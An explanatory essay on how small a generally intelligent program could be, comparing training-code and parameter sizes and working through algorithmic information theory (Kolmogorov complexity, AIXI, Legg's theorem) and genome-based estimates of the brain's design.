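# Could a program of a few megabytes be generally intelligent? The size of knowledge and the size of learned parameters

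## Which program is meant, and what counts towards its size

The size of a program is the number of bits, each a 0 or 1, needed to write it down. General intelligence means the ability to learn and do the range of cognitive tasks that a competent adult human can. People have asked how small a generally intelligent program could be for about as long as electronic computers have existed. One possible answer is a few megabytes, meaning 1 to 10 MB. A megabyte is a million bytes of eight bits each, so this is 8 to 80 million bits, about as much as two or three photographs take up on a phone. Nobody has written such a program, so any answer is an estimate.

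The size of a present-day AI system depends on whether we count only the code that trains it or also its learned parameters. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and what it can do depends on its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training sets. The training code can be very short. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains a small model of the GPT type, the design behind ChatGPT, and then generates text with it. At roughly 40 characters a line, the file takes up about 8 kilobytes. The French company Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model Mistral Large 4, which take up a little over a terabyte (a million megabytes) at one byte each. That is more than a hundred million times the size of the script, and a few megabytes falls between the two.

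### Turing's estimate and his child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years a machine with a storage capacity of some 10^9 bits (125 MB) would play the imitation game well. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Playing well meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Turing defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of different states a computer can be in, so a wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits. The Manchester computer he worked with had about 165,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes.

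Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for this. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favoured the lower values, supposed that most of the capacity was used to store visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits, twice his figure for the game. He also mentioned 10^7 bits (1.25 MB, just inside the range of a few megabytes), but only as a store that engineers could already build in 1950, without claiming that it would be enough. Five minutes of passable conversation is also much less demanding than the full range of what an adult can do.

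He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might fill the store by hand in fifty years. (With no days off, they would write about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, so he was picturing the whole store as handwritten program.) This seemed slow to him, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He gave no size for the mechanism. He allowed that a builder might prefer to start with a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would take up most of the store. Researchers still disagree about how much content has to be written by hand.

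Turing had in mind both an adult program of 125 MB and a smaller child program, of unknown size, that grows into the adult as it learns.

### What a parameter weighs

A model's size in bytes depends on its number of parameters and its numerical precision, the number of bits that store each parameter. Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.05 at 8 bits. People round the parameters more coarsely still to run a model on smaller machines. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports a 4-bit version of about 610 gigabytes, 2-bit versions of 302 to 378 and a 1-bit version of 233. Dividing these sizes by the number of parameters gives about 4.6 bits, 2.3 to 2.9 bits and 1.8 bits, so the labels understate the bits used and file size is a safer measure. Lautier adds that no public measurement exists of what the harsher rounding loses.

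Mistral also lists 52 billion "active" parameters for the same model, which causes confusion. The network consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each step uses only four of the 128, plus one that is always on. At 8 bits each, the active parameters take up 52 gigabytes. But other steps use other experts, so the file has to hold all of them.

A model's file size is only an upper bound on the space it needs, since somebody may find a shorter way to write the same thing. Experimenters have had to measure how many bits of fact each parameter actually holds.

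### Description length and the shortest program

The general notion behind all these figures is description length, the number of bits it takes to specify an object under a stated code. Change the code and the length changes, as it did with the rounding. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of that freedom by allowing every code that a computer can decode and taking the shortest result. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, defines it for a string of symbols x as

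K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program that makes U output x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

The Python program `print("7"*1000000)` outputs a million sevens and is 18 characters long, or 144 bits. A million rolls of a fair ten-sided die can produce 10^1,000,000 different sequences, and giving each its own program takes programs of about 3.32 million bits, or 415 kilobytes. Programs more than ten bytes shorter than that could output at most one in 2^80 of the sequences, or about one in 10^24, so nearly every sequence has no program much shorter than 415 kilobytes.

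A million digits of π look just like the die rolls, but a few lines of code can produce them. Turing wrote a similarly unpredictable program for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers from those it had already given. Complicated behaviour therefore does not prove that a program is long, so the complexity of intelligent behaviour does not by itself rule out a program of a few megabytes.

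K doesn't include running time or memory, so a program that needs a trillion years counts the same as one of equal length that needs a second. No procedure computes K in general, but any working program gives an upper bound on it. A working 5 MB program would therefore prove that 5 MB is enough, although fifty years of failing to find one would prove very little about whether one exists.

### The cost of choosing a language

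The definition fixes one computer U, which amounts to fixing a programming language, and a different choice gives a different K. The difference has a limit. Suppose somebody writes, in language B, an interpreter for language A that is c bits long. Any program in A then runs in B with the interpreter placed in front of it, so

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c.

The constant c is the same for every x. This is the invariance theorem, which Hutter credits to work by Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin in the 1960s. For theoretical purposes, the choice of language matters little, because c becomes negligible as objects grow.

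The constant added for the programming language is not obviously negligible at 10 MB. Karpathy's script uses no outside libraries, but it does use Python, and the interpreter with its standard library takes up tens of megabytes on an ordinary computer. If all of that counts, an 8-kilobyte program exceeds the 10 MB limit several times over. That count is too high, because the script uses only a small part of Python. Nicholas Carlini's program in the language C gives a better estimate of the unavoidable size. It runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in about 3,000 bytes, including 700 for basic matrix arithmetic, 300 for a fast matrix multiplication routine and 600 for the network design itself. The program only runs the model, using parameters that somebody else has trained, and it still needs a C compiler, but it suggests that the constant for this kind of software is closer to kilobytes than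 to megabytes.

The theorem does not limit how large c can be. Anyone can invent a language in which the single instruction "1" stands for the whole of Mistral Large 4, so that a terabyte model has a one-bit description. The only way to prevent this is to choose the language before looking at the program, and to choose one with a short definition.

### Four versions of the question

"A small intelligent program" can mean at least four different things, so we still need to choose which one to measure.

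A *learning program* starts with little knowledge and becomes competent from supplied data or experience. Its size includes its code and whatever it uses from libraries. The data, the hardware and the memory it fills while learning do not count, even if that memory ends up holding a terabyte of parameters. Turing's child machine is an example, and the human genome gives an upper bound on the size of the one learner known to work. Hutter's conditional complexity K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input, expresses the idea exactly. Given the training data, the parameters of a large model have a very short description, consisting of the training code, settings and random seed, provided that the run repeats bit for bit.

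A *closed program* receives no outside data and must produce intelligence by computation alone, for instance by simulating a world in which intelligent creatures evolve. Every bit of the program counts towards its size, including any text or tables its author builds in. Running time and memory are unlimited and do not count. Plain K(x) fits this version best, which is also the version furthest from anything anyone could run.

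A *finished agent* is a program that is already competent, runs at a usable speed and contains all its knowledge, so its size includes its code, libraries, parameters and stored text. The data and computing used to make it do not count, because they are not part of the finished program. Whether runtime memory counts depends on the measure. Carlini warns that his 3,000-byte program can require about 100 gigabytes of memory when it runs the largest GPT-2 on long texts. Turing's storage capacity would include that memory. Description length leaves it out, because blank memory contains no information about the agent, and this is the more useful convention for asking how much an agent has to contain.

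A *core with a store* is a small system that reasons and looks up facts in an external memory. Its size includes the core's code and parameters, along with all the knowledge the core needs to read the store and recognise what to look up, but not the store itself. This version is the easiest to cheat at, because someone could put a trained model in the store and reduce the core to one line that loads it. The core's size is therefore only meaningful if the store is limited to ordinary reference material, such as an encyclopaedia.

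All four exclude hardware from the program's size, assuming the chip is general-purpose. If a trained network were etched into the chip, the network's size would go uncounted, as happens with the one-bit language.

A program may ignore its input, so the shortest program that becomes competent with data is no longer, up to a constant, than the shortest that does so without data. The shortest closed program is in turn no longer than the smallest finished agent, because a finished agent needs no training data and the closed program also has unlimited time. When an agent has a store, its core need be no larger than a finished agent either, because an agent that never consults its store is still a core with a store. The finished agent is therefore the most demanding of the four versions. A 10 MB finished agent would settle all four in favour of the few-megabyte answer, but a proof that finished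 agents need a terabyte would leave the other three open.

### A ledger in bytes

Karpathy's February 2026 script is a demonstration in which a network of 4,192 parameters learns to make up plausible names. He says that it contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". His earlier project is a fairer example of working code. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes it as a complete ChatGPT-style system in around 8,000 lines, mostly Python, including the code for training the model, running it and serving a web page to type into. Training a model that can hold a conversation costs about $100 in rented computing. The code relies on PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks that takes up hundreds of megabytes or more once installed.

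Ten trillion tokens is a reasonable round figure for the training data of a large current model, though it is not Mistral's own figure. A token is a fragment of a word, about four bytes of English text, so the training data comes to about 40 terabytes.

| Item | Size | Compared with 10 MB | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt, 200 lines | about 8 KB | 1/1,250 | learning program |
| nanochat, 8,000 lines at 40 bytes | about 320 KB | 1/31 | learning program |
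| Carlini's GPT-2 program, without parameters | about 3 KB | 1/3,300 | finished agent, as its code |
| PyTorch as installed | hundreds of MB or more | tens of times or more | any version that uses it, if charged whole |
| Training text, 10 trillion tokens | 40 TB | 4 million times | closed program, if built in |
| Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits | 1.05 TB | 105,000 times | finished agent |
| Mistral Large 4, 4-bit file | about 610 GB | 61,000 times | finished agent |
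| Turing's machine of 10^9 bits | 125 MB | 12.5 times | finished agent, with its memory |

One person may point to nanochat and say that a megabyte is plenty, while another points to Mistral Large 4 and says that a megabyte is too small by a factor of a million. They can agree on every row of the table, because the first is counting the code but not the training text, and the second is counting the parameters. Someone who says "several hundred megabytes" is probably counting all of PyTorch.

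Each version of the question leaves something different open. For learning programs, the code is certainly small, and the open question is whether code like this, given enough data and computing, ever reaches the competence of an adult. The two Karpathy projects don't settle that, since neither produces anything close. For finished agents, the open question is how far the terabyte can shrink. Rounding the parameters more coarsely won't be enough, because fitting Mistral Large 4 into 10 MB would leave one bit for every 13,000 parameters. An agent of that size would have to know far less, or store what it knows in a quite different form.

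## What theory permits with unlimited and with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the simplest case is an infinitely fast computer. On such a computer, an intelligent program could very probably be much shorter than a few megabytes. The question is harder for real computers, because a short program may depend on results that would take too long to recompute, and storing those results takes space.

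### Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict a sequence of bits without knowing in advance what kind of process produces it. Take a universal computer U and feed it fair coin flips instead of a program. Some of these random programs print output that begins with x, the bits seen so far. Solomonoff's prior ξ(x) is the probability of this:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output on U begins with x.

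Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so shorter programs count for more. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

This predictor learns quickly. If the shortest program for a sequence is K bits long, the predictor makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. For a sequence generated by a 10 MB program, that means at most 80 million mistakes. The bound holds because the weight of the sequence so far starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least half with each wrong guess, but never drops below 2^(−K), the weight contributed by the shortest program alone. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a similar bound for sequences that are partly random: the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the true distribution, plus a constant.

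Hutter's AIXI extends this from predicting to acting. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action y_k and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI chooses

y_k = the action that maximises [ max over p of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q) ].

The sum runs over every program q that would have produced the agent's observations so far, given its past actions. Each q is a possible world. The maximum is over every policy p (a rule for acting) that agrees with the past actions and takes action y_k next. V(p, q) is the total reward p would collect in world q up to some horizon.

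Both formulas fit in a few lines because they contain no knowledge of the world. A loop that lists all programs takes little code, and the observations then eliminate the programs that don't fit. But no computer can finish either sum, because some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approach ξ from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how far its estimate is from the true value. AIXI is therefore a definition rather than a program with a size in bits, and its brevity does not yet show that a short intelligent program exists.

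AIXI's guarantees are also weaker than the predictor's. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But he showed that no universal agent can always catch up with one that knew its environment from the start. He gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs flat and then never works again, so it can't learn from the mistake. Such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive, and Hutter adds that these may be more than rudimentary.

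### What AIXItl would cost to run

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It first searches all strings of a set length for valid proofs that some program never overestimates the reward it can expect, and it keeps the proven programs that are at most l bits long. In every cycle, it runs each of these programs for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward, and AIXItl carries out the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a program could have its action chosen every time by outputting an enormous estimate.

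AIXItl consists of a fixed part and three numbers: l, t and the length of the proofs. Even a number as large as 80 million takes only 27 bits to write down. The fixed part must include rules of logic, a proof checker and a definition of a universal computer. Hutter gives no size for it, but software of this kind can be small, so kilobytes seem a fair guess.

The running time is on the order of 2^l × t per cycle. There are about 2^(80 million) programs of up to 10 MB, a number with 24 million digits. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe tested 10^20 programs a second for 10^18 seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, together they could test all programs only up to about 49 bytes long. Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs, so searching for them should take even longer.

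If we raise l from 10 MB to the 1.05 terabytes of Mistral Large 4, AIXItl grows by only 16 bits. A small program can therefore search for very large agents, and we can't infer from its size how large an agent it needs to find. AIXItl can be no more capable than the best program within its limits, and it is guaranteed to match that program only if the program comes with a proof of the required kind. Nobody has such a proof for a trained language model, so AIXItl could pass over agents that work well.

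### Testing every program and keeping the best

A cruder argument does without the proofs. A program could list all programs from shortest to longest, give each one a time-limited exam in general intelligence, and print the first one that passes. The search program then serves as a description of the program it prints, however large that program is. The loop takes perhaps a few hundred bytes, but a self-contained search program must also include the exam, so the description is well under a megabyte only if the exam is. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a study of how much computation different achievements take, gives a formal version: if one fixed program can check the requirements, then the shortest description of something that meets them is no longer than a constant. That constant doesn't include the length of the requirements, because the paper supplies them as an input.

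The exam has to be too long for a small program to pass by storing the answer key. A thousand questions with four options each have a key of only 2,000 bits, so a program of little more than 250 bytes could pass this way. A search that starts with the shortest programs would find that program or a similar one first. To rule out every answer key of up to 10 MB, the exam needs over 40 million such questions, and its full text would be larger than 10 MB.

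A short exam can avoid this by using a rule to generate problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as proving theorems. A few kilobytes of code could produce an endless supply of these, and a time limit would keep candidates from passing by brute force. This would test reasoning well, but not whether a candidate can calm an angry customer or write a good obituary, because nobody knows a short rule for marking those. An examiner who can mark them may have to be about as intelligent as the candidates, which would make the argument circular. I expect an exam in abstract reasoning and learning to fit in a few megabytes, but an exam in everything that adults do might not.

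The exam also doesn't determine what the winning program will try to do afterwards. AIXI gets its goal from external rewards, so the formula doesn't have to specify one. A closed program meant to act as people wish would have to contain a description of those wishes or a way to find them out, and nobody has a convincing estimate of how long that would be. A useful agent would need this addition, but an agent could be capable without it.

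### Simulating a universe

A closed program could instead let intelligence evolve. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a short program that computes every computable universe. It runs all programs on an alphabetical list, giving the first every second step, the next every second remaining step, and so on, so each program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Computing just one of these universes usually takes a much longer program, because most of their histories are random and have no short description.

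Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, makes the same point about our own universe. He supposes that its laws take about 500 bits, a guess at the length of the final equations. A 500-bit program would then compute all of space and time, including every human brain. But to print a single brain, the program would also have to specify where that brain is.

If the universe had only one possible history, specifying a place and time in it would take few bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^83 litres, so singling out one litre takes 278 bits, and singling out one second since the Big Bang takes another 59. That makes 337 bits, or about 42 bytes. Quantum randomness greatly increases the number of bits needed, because the laws of physics give only probabilities for what happens next. A simulation that follows every possibility contains an immense number of different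 Earths, as well as places with no Earth. Yudkowsky estimates that finding our Earth among them would take about as many bits as listing the positions of all its atoms.

But the program can be much shorter if any intelligence will do. It can replace quantum randomness with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small seed into a long string of random-looking bits. It then needs a seed for which intelligent creatures appear somewhere in the simulated universe. If one seed in 2^b works, a seed of roughly b bits should be enough. Even if only one simulated universe in 10^1,000,000 produced intelligence, the seed would take up about 415 kilobytes. A 10 MB program could hold a long enough seed for odds of one in 10^24,000,000. This assumes that a computer can simulate the relevant physics, which Hutter also thinks likely.

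The program still has to find the creatures. Yudkowsky describes a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the organism with the highest score. That organism's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the program, including its scoring rule, plus a constant. The scoring rule is again an exam, so the earlier objections apply to it.

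The winner would not speak English or know where Paris is. Yudkowsky argues that looking at the real stars helps a mind work out where in the universe it is, but teaches it no mathematics that it couldn't learn from a simulated sky. An adult's competence includes many local facts, starting with a language. Any program that has to do an adult's job on Earth must either contain those facts or get them from outside data.

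### Legg's theorem

While the arguments so far show how small a program could be, Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that some programs have to be large. His predictors are programs that read a finite string of bits and always guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late that is. Legg proved that even with unlimited time, memory and data, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant.

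The proof uses diagonalisation to build, for any predictor p, an infinite sequence that p gets wrong at every step. Each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it, starting with its prediction before it has seen any. If p always predicts that the last bit will repeat, for example, the sequence alternates, as in 101010…. A program can generate the sequence using p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then this one must have a complexity above n, because p can't learn it. Therefore p must have a complexity of at least about n.

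A predictor of roughly this size exists. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that keep printing forever, and uses this count to determine how many programs to wait for before making a prediction. For n = 80 million, storing the count takes about 54 bits more than n. The count therefore takes up nearly all of the 10 MB predictor, which contains no facts about the world.

A predictor can be simpler than the world it predicts, because it can learn from data. For example, a sequence that repeats the same random gigabyte forever is very complex, yet a tiny program can learn it by waiting for the first repetition. So the theorem does not imply, as some people think, that an AI must be as complex as the world it predicts.

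The sequences that do require a large predictor are also practically impossible to produce. Legg describes a predictor of small, fixed size that learns every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first that fits to predict the next bit. A sequence that it never learns must reach or exceed the 2^n limit again and again. By the 400th bit, that limit is over 10^120 steps, more than a hundred times the number of programs that all those atoms could test, so nature presumably produces no such sequences.

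The theorem becomes more relevant when the predictor has limited time. Legg notes that the same proof works if we count computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. An opponent with a copy of a program and slightly more computing power can then contradict its every prediction. This applies equally to a 10 MB program, a terabyte model and an exact copy of a person. Yudkowsky points out that although solving every problem of complexity up to N requires a complexity above N, more complexity does not necessarily bring more ability, since adding random bits also increases complexity. Legg's theorem therefore gives little reason to think that general intelligence needs more than a few megabytes.

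### Chaitin's limit on proofs

Proving that one particular agent, such as a trained model, has no short description would be more direct. But Gregory Chaitin showed that such proofs work only up to a low limit. For every consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any specific x, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Yet K(x) > L is true of all but finitely many objects.

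The reason is that a program could search through all proofs until it found one that K(x) > L for some x, and then print that x. The program consists of a fixed part plus about log2(L) bits for the number L, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. It would then print an x that was proved to have no program that short, which is a contradiction. L only needs to be slightly larger than the length of the proof-searching program, so it is probably kilobytes at most. Legg uses a similar argument to show that, beyond some n, no proof can establish that a specific predictor learns everything up to complexity n. He expects that limit to be on the order of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

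Nobody will be able to prove, from any ordinary system of axioms, that Mistral Large 4 has no description under 10 MB. This limit no longer applies if the description must also run within a fixed time, because one could in principle run all 2^(80 million) candidates for that long and see what they do. A proof that finished agents need a certain size is therefore possible in principle, but nobody knows a practical way to find one.

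### How much storage computation can replace

When computation is limited, the length of the shortest program that can do a task depends on the limit. Sunehag calls this length the task's work-bounded complexity. In one of his examples, a system has to find a secret string of n bits and can only test guesses. Given the first λ bits, it needs up to 2^(n−λ) tests to find the rest, so each bit given in advance halves the work. A trillion tests therefore replace only about 40 bits, or 5 bytes, and saving a kilobyte this way would multiply the work by 2^8000. If every problem were like this, extra computation could replace very little storage.

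Other problems have programs that are both short and fast. Sunehag also describes a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, every cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Computing one cell after 1,048,576 steps by simulation takes about 550 billion updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the answer depends on only two of the starting cells. A program of a few bytes can walk along the row once and add them, which takes about a million operations. A better method can therefore make a program faster without making it longer, although somebody has to find it first.

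At run time, search can make up for a weaker model if there is a way to check the answers. In another of Sunehag's examples, one system solves a task in 1 attempt out of 10 and another in 2 out of 5. To succeed with 90 per cent reliability, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5, so the weaker system can match the stronger one with about four times the computation. If the weaker system succeeded only once in a billion attempts, it would need 2.3 billion. Search does not help with a question such as a stranger's date of birth, because the system cannot tell which guess is right.

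Parameters can also replace search. Researchers have trained a neural network on the values that a chess engine's search assigns to moves, and Sunehag notes that the network plays strongly without searching. Its parameters hold the results of the engine's earlier searches. How many parameters a given amount of search can replace depends on the task, and theory gives no general rate.

### Epiplexity and AlphaZero

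Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Take all the models P that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + the expected value of log2(1/P(x)),

which is the number of bits for the model plus the number needed to encode the data x with its help. The size |P| of the best model is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that such an observer can extract. The other term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area under a network's training-loss curve above the final loss, a close relative of prequential coding.

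A megabyte of output from a strong pseudorandom generator with a 32-byte seed has tiny Kolmogorov complexity, since the generator and the seed reproduce all of it. For an observer who lacks the seed and has ordinary computing power, it is a megabyte of time-bounded entropy with almost no epiplexity. By contrast, Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which a simple rule updates a grid of cells, produces patterns that travel and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time would just apply the rule, but one with limited time does better by learning about these patterns, and its model ends up containing more structure than the program that made the data.

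The clearest case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned only from the rules of the game and from playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in its weights came from. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the weights have a very low Kolmogorov complexity. A program that produces the weights after ten billion games is only ten digits longer than one that produces the weights after one game, but only the weights from ten billion games produce good play. The weights are large and useful because they save someone who needs a move within the next minute from having to wait for those games to be played.

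AlphaZero shows that computation can replace a lot of stored knowledge without an infeasible blind search. It could improve a little at a time, since slightly better play wins more games. It could also practise without limit, because the rules are enough to simulate the game perfectly and determine who has won. Mathematics and much of programming are similar, but history, geography and vocabulary are not, since no amount of computation can derive the name of a river from short rules. The case for a small intelligent program therefore depends a good deal on how much of an adult's competence can be worked out from short rules, as in Go, and how much consists of facts that must be stored.

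### Weights as advice

Language models contain both kinds of content. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) treats a trained model as an efficient procedure for computing the probabilities of texts, with its weights as *advice*. In complexity theory, advice is extra information that an algorithm gets for free and that depends only on the length of the input. Fortnow compares about a trillion parameters with inputs of up to about a million tokens, so the advice is roughly as large as the square of the input length. Answering a question takes seconds or minutes, while training takes months and could not be repeated for every question. His blog post *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) adds that the weights encode a compressed view of the training data together with the extra computation needed to process it.

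The output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator has a short explanation, but no practical model can make use of it. Fortnow also proves that any efficient model that does at least as well as coin flips at predicting this output must be almost the same as coin flips. This holds even for models with very large weights, as long as their size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

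But a few bytes of the right advice can help a great deal. Fortnow considers texts that each consist of an encrypted message followed by the original, with the same key used for every text. A model with the key in its weights can predict the second half perfectly. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, yet no efficient training procedure could find it from examples without breaking the cipher. So a finished agent may contain something short that no practical learning program could discover.

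It's an open question whether human intelligence contains anything like this. Hutter suggests that evolution, through an enormous amount of computation, could have encoded in our genes something that guides our reasoning and that a simple algorithm would take far too long to find. If so, a builder could copy that information from genes or brains, and the program would grow by the size of what was copied.

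### What remains open for each version

Theory strongly suggests that a few megabytes would be enough for a closed program, if any intelligence counts and a short exam can recognise it. Nobody could ever run such a program, so it would have no practical use.

For learning programs, Legg's fixed-size predictor suggests that kilobytes would be enough with unlimited time. With realistic time, no theorem shows whether a small program would be enough. Hutter holds that intelligence is simple in theory, but he accepts that a practical system should start with special-purpose methods, probably many of them, to save computation. He also warns that a builder could supply these methods in the first batch of data, but that it would be cheating not to count them as part of the program. The size of a practical learner therefore depends on how many such methods it needs, and working learners, whether animals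 or software, are better evidence on that than theory.

A finished agent has to store whatever it can't work out in time. An agent that can reproduce N bits of patternless information must be at least about N bits long, however clever it is. No one knows how to prove a similar minimum for skills. Complexity theorists have very few methods for showing that a given amount of stored information is too little for a task, so a terabyte could be necessary or mostly waste.

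A core can leave most facts in an external store, but not the skill to use them quickly. An encyclopaedia contains results of earlier computation, such as theorems and recipes, but finding, understanding and applying them takes further computation. If a small core can do this by reasoning step by step, a few megabytes might be enough. But if fluent reasoning itself depends on a large stock of precomputed patterns, as strong chess without search does, the core will be large even if the store holds every fact.

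## Estimating from the genome

The human brain is the only learner known to reach general intelligence, and it develops from a fertilised egg whose genome has a known length. The design of at least one general learner therefore takes up no more bits than that genome contains, apart from whatever the rest of the egg and its surroundings contribute. This estimate doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used this argument to put the design of the brain at about 25 MB, and biologists attacked both his arithmetic and his logic.

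### Counting and compressing the letters

DNA is a chain of base pairs, each of which is one of four types (A, C, G or T) and so takes two bits to store. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, which describes the first version without gaps, counts 3,054,815,472 base pairs, or 764 MB. Adding the Y chromosome, which that version lacks, would bring the total to about 3.1 billion base pairs, or 775 MB. Everyone carries two sets of chromosomes, but the sets are so alike that the second adds only a few megabytes.

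Kurzweil's figures are much lower. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he wrote that only 23 million of the genome's 800 million bytes are useful information. He reached this figure by removing repeated sequences, such as Alu, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times. By 2010 his figure was 50 million bytes, and he described the method as lossless compression, which means a computer could restore every letter of the genome. He assigned half of the 50 million bytes to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code.

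Lossless compression doesn't bring the genome close to 50 MB. Repeats make up 53.9 per cent of the complete genome, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*. Even if we could delete them all and restore them without storing any extra data, the other 1.4 billion letters would take up about 350 MB. In practice, repeats save less than this, because each copy has its own mutations, which a lossless code has to record. *Data compression for sequencing data* calls one person's genome "almost incompressible" and reports that one of the strongest DNA compressors shrinks a genome by a factor of up to about five. If that factor is relative to the usual format of one byte per letter, the compressed genome takes 1.6 bits per letter, or about 610 MB.

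*Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020) describes software that stores a person's whole genome in about 4 MB by listing only its differences from a reference genome, which anyone decoding the file must already have. The 4 MB therefore measures how much one person differs from another and excludes the design they share.

### How much of the genome matters

Kurzweil's 50 MB makes more sense as an estimate of how much of the genome has a function. If mutations at a position are harmful, their carriers leave fewer descendants, so the letter there changes more slowly over evolutionary time than it would by chance. Geneticists call such positions constrained.

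*Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023) aligns the genomes of 240 species and compares their rates of change with those in ancient repeats, which presumably do nothing. It estimates that at least 332 million letters of the human genome, or 10.7 per cent, are constrained, which comes to 83 MB at two bits each. It reliably identifies only 101 million of these letters individually, or about 25 MB. The 25 MB happens to match Kurzweil's figure for the brain, but it covers the whole body and omits weakly constrained positions.

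Comparing distant species can miss functions that arose recently. To allow for this, Rands, Meader and colleagues compared both close and distant relatives in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014). Their 8.2 per cent corresponds to about 63 MB. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025), Di, Ramesh and colleagues instead used differences among living people, and found that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9 per cent of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Adding the protein-coding DNA gives roughly 60 to 75 MB.

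To put an upper bound on the learner's size, we need an upper limit on functional DNA, but "at least 332 million letters" is a lower limit. Grens, in *Most of Human Genome Nonfunctional*, reports an upper limit of 25 per cent, or 191 MB, from the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur. Graur argues that the more of the genome is functional, the more new mutations do harm, and the more children couples need for enough healthy ones to survive. He calculated that if 80 per cent of the genome were functional, as the large ENCODE project had claimed in 2012, each couple would need 15 children on average, and all but two would have to die or fail to reproduce. The reliability of his limit depends on his model of how mutations affect reproduction.

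Two bits per letter is also a high estimate. If either of two letters works equally well at some position, that position carries only one bit. Nobody has measured how much this lowers the total across the whole genome, so 60 to 190 MB is a reasonable range for the functional part, and the true figure is probably towards the lower end.

### Nielsen's comparison with chimpanzees

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen starts from the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is about 125 million base pairs. At two bits per base pair, that is 250 million bits, or 31 MB. He assigns half of this to the brain "for the sake of argument", which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 MB. At one bit per letter of English, that is about 25 million words, about 30 times the length of the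 King James Bible.

Most of these differences probably do nothing. If 10.7 per cent of them were constrained, the same share as in the whole genome, the functional difference would be about 3.3 MB, or less if, as expected, constrained letters differ less often. This estimate is within a few megabytes, but it has the same flaw as the 4 MB personal genome. It covers only the changes needed to turn a chimpanzee into a human, and a program would also need everything the two share. Nielsen acknowledges that the key to intelligence may be mostly in the shared part, but he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the difference.

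| Estimate | Size | What someone measured | What someone assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 764 MB | number of letters | nothing further |
| Graur's limit on functional DNA | 191 MB | fertility and mutation rates | his model of harm to reproduction |
| Constrained DNA | at least 83 MB | slow change across 240 species | two bits per letter |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 50 MB, with 25 MB for the brain | number of letters | the compression and the brain's half |
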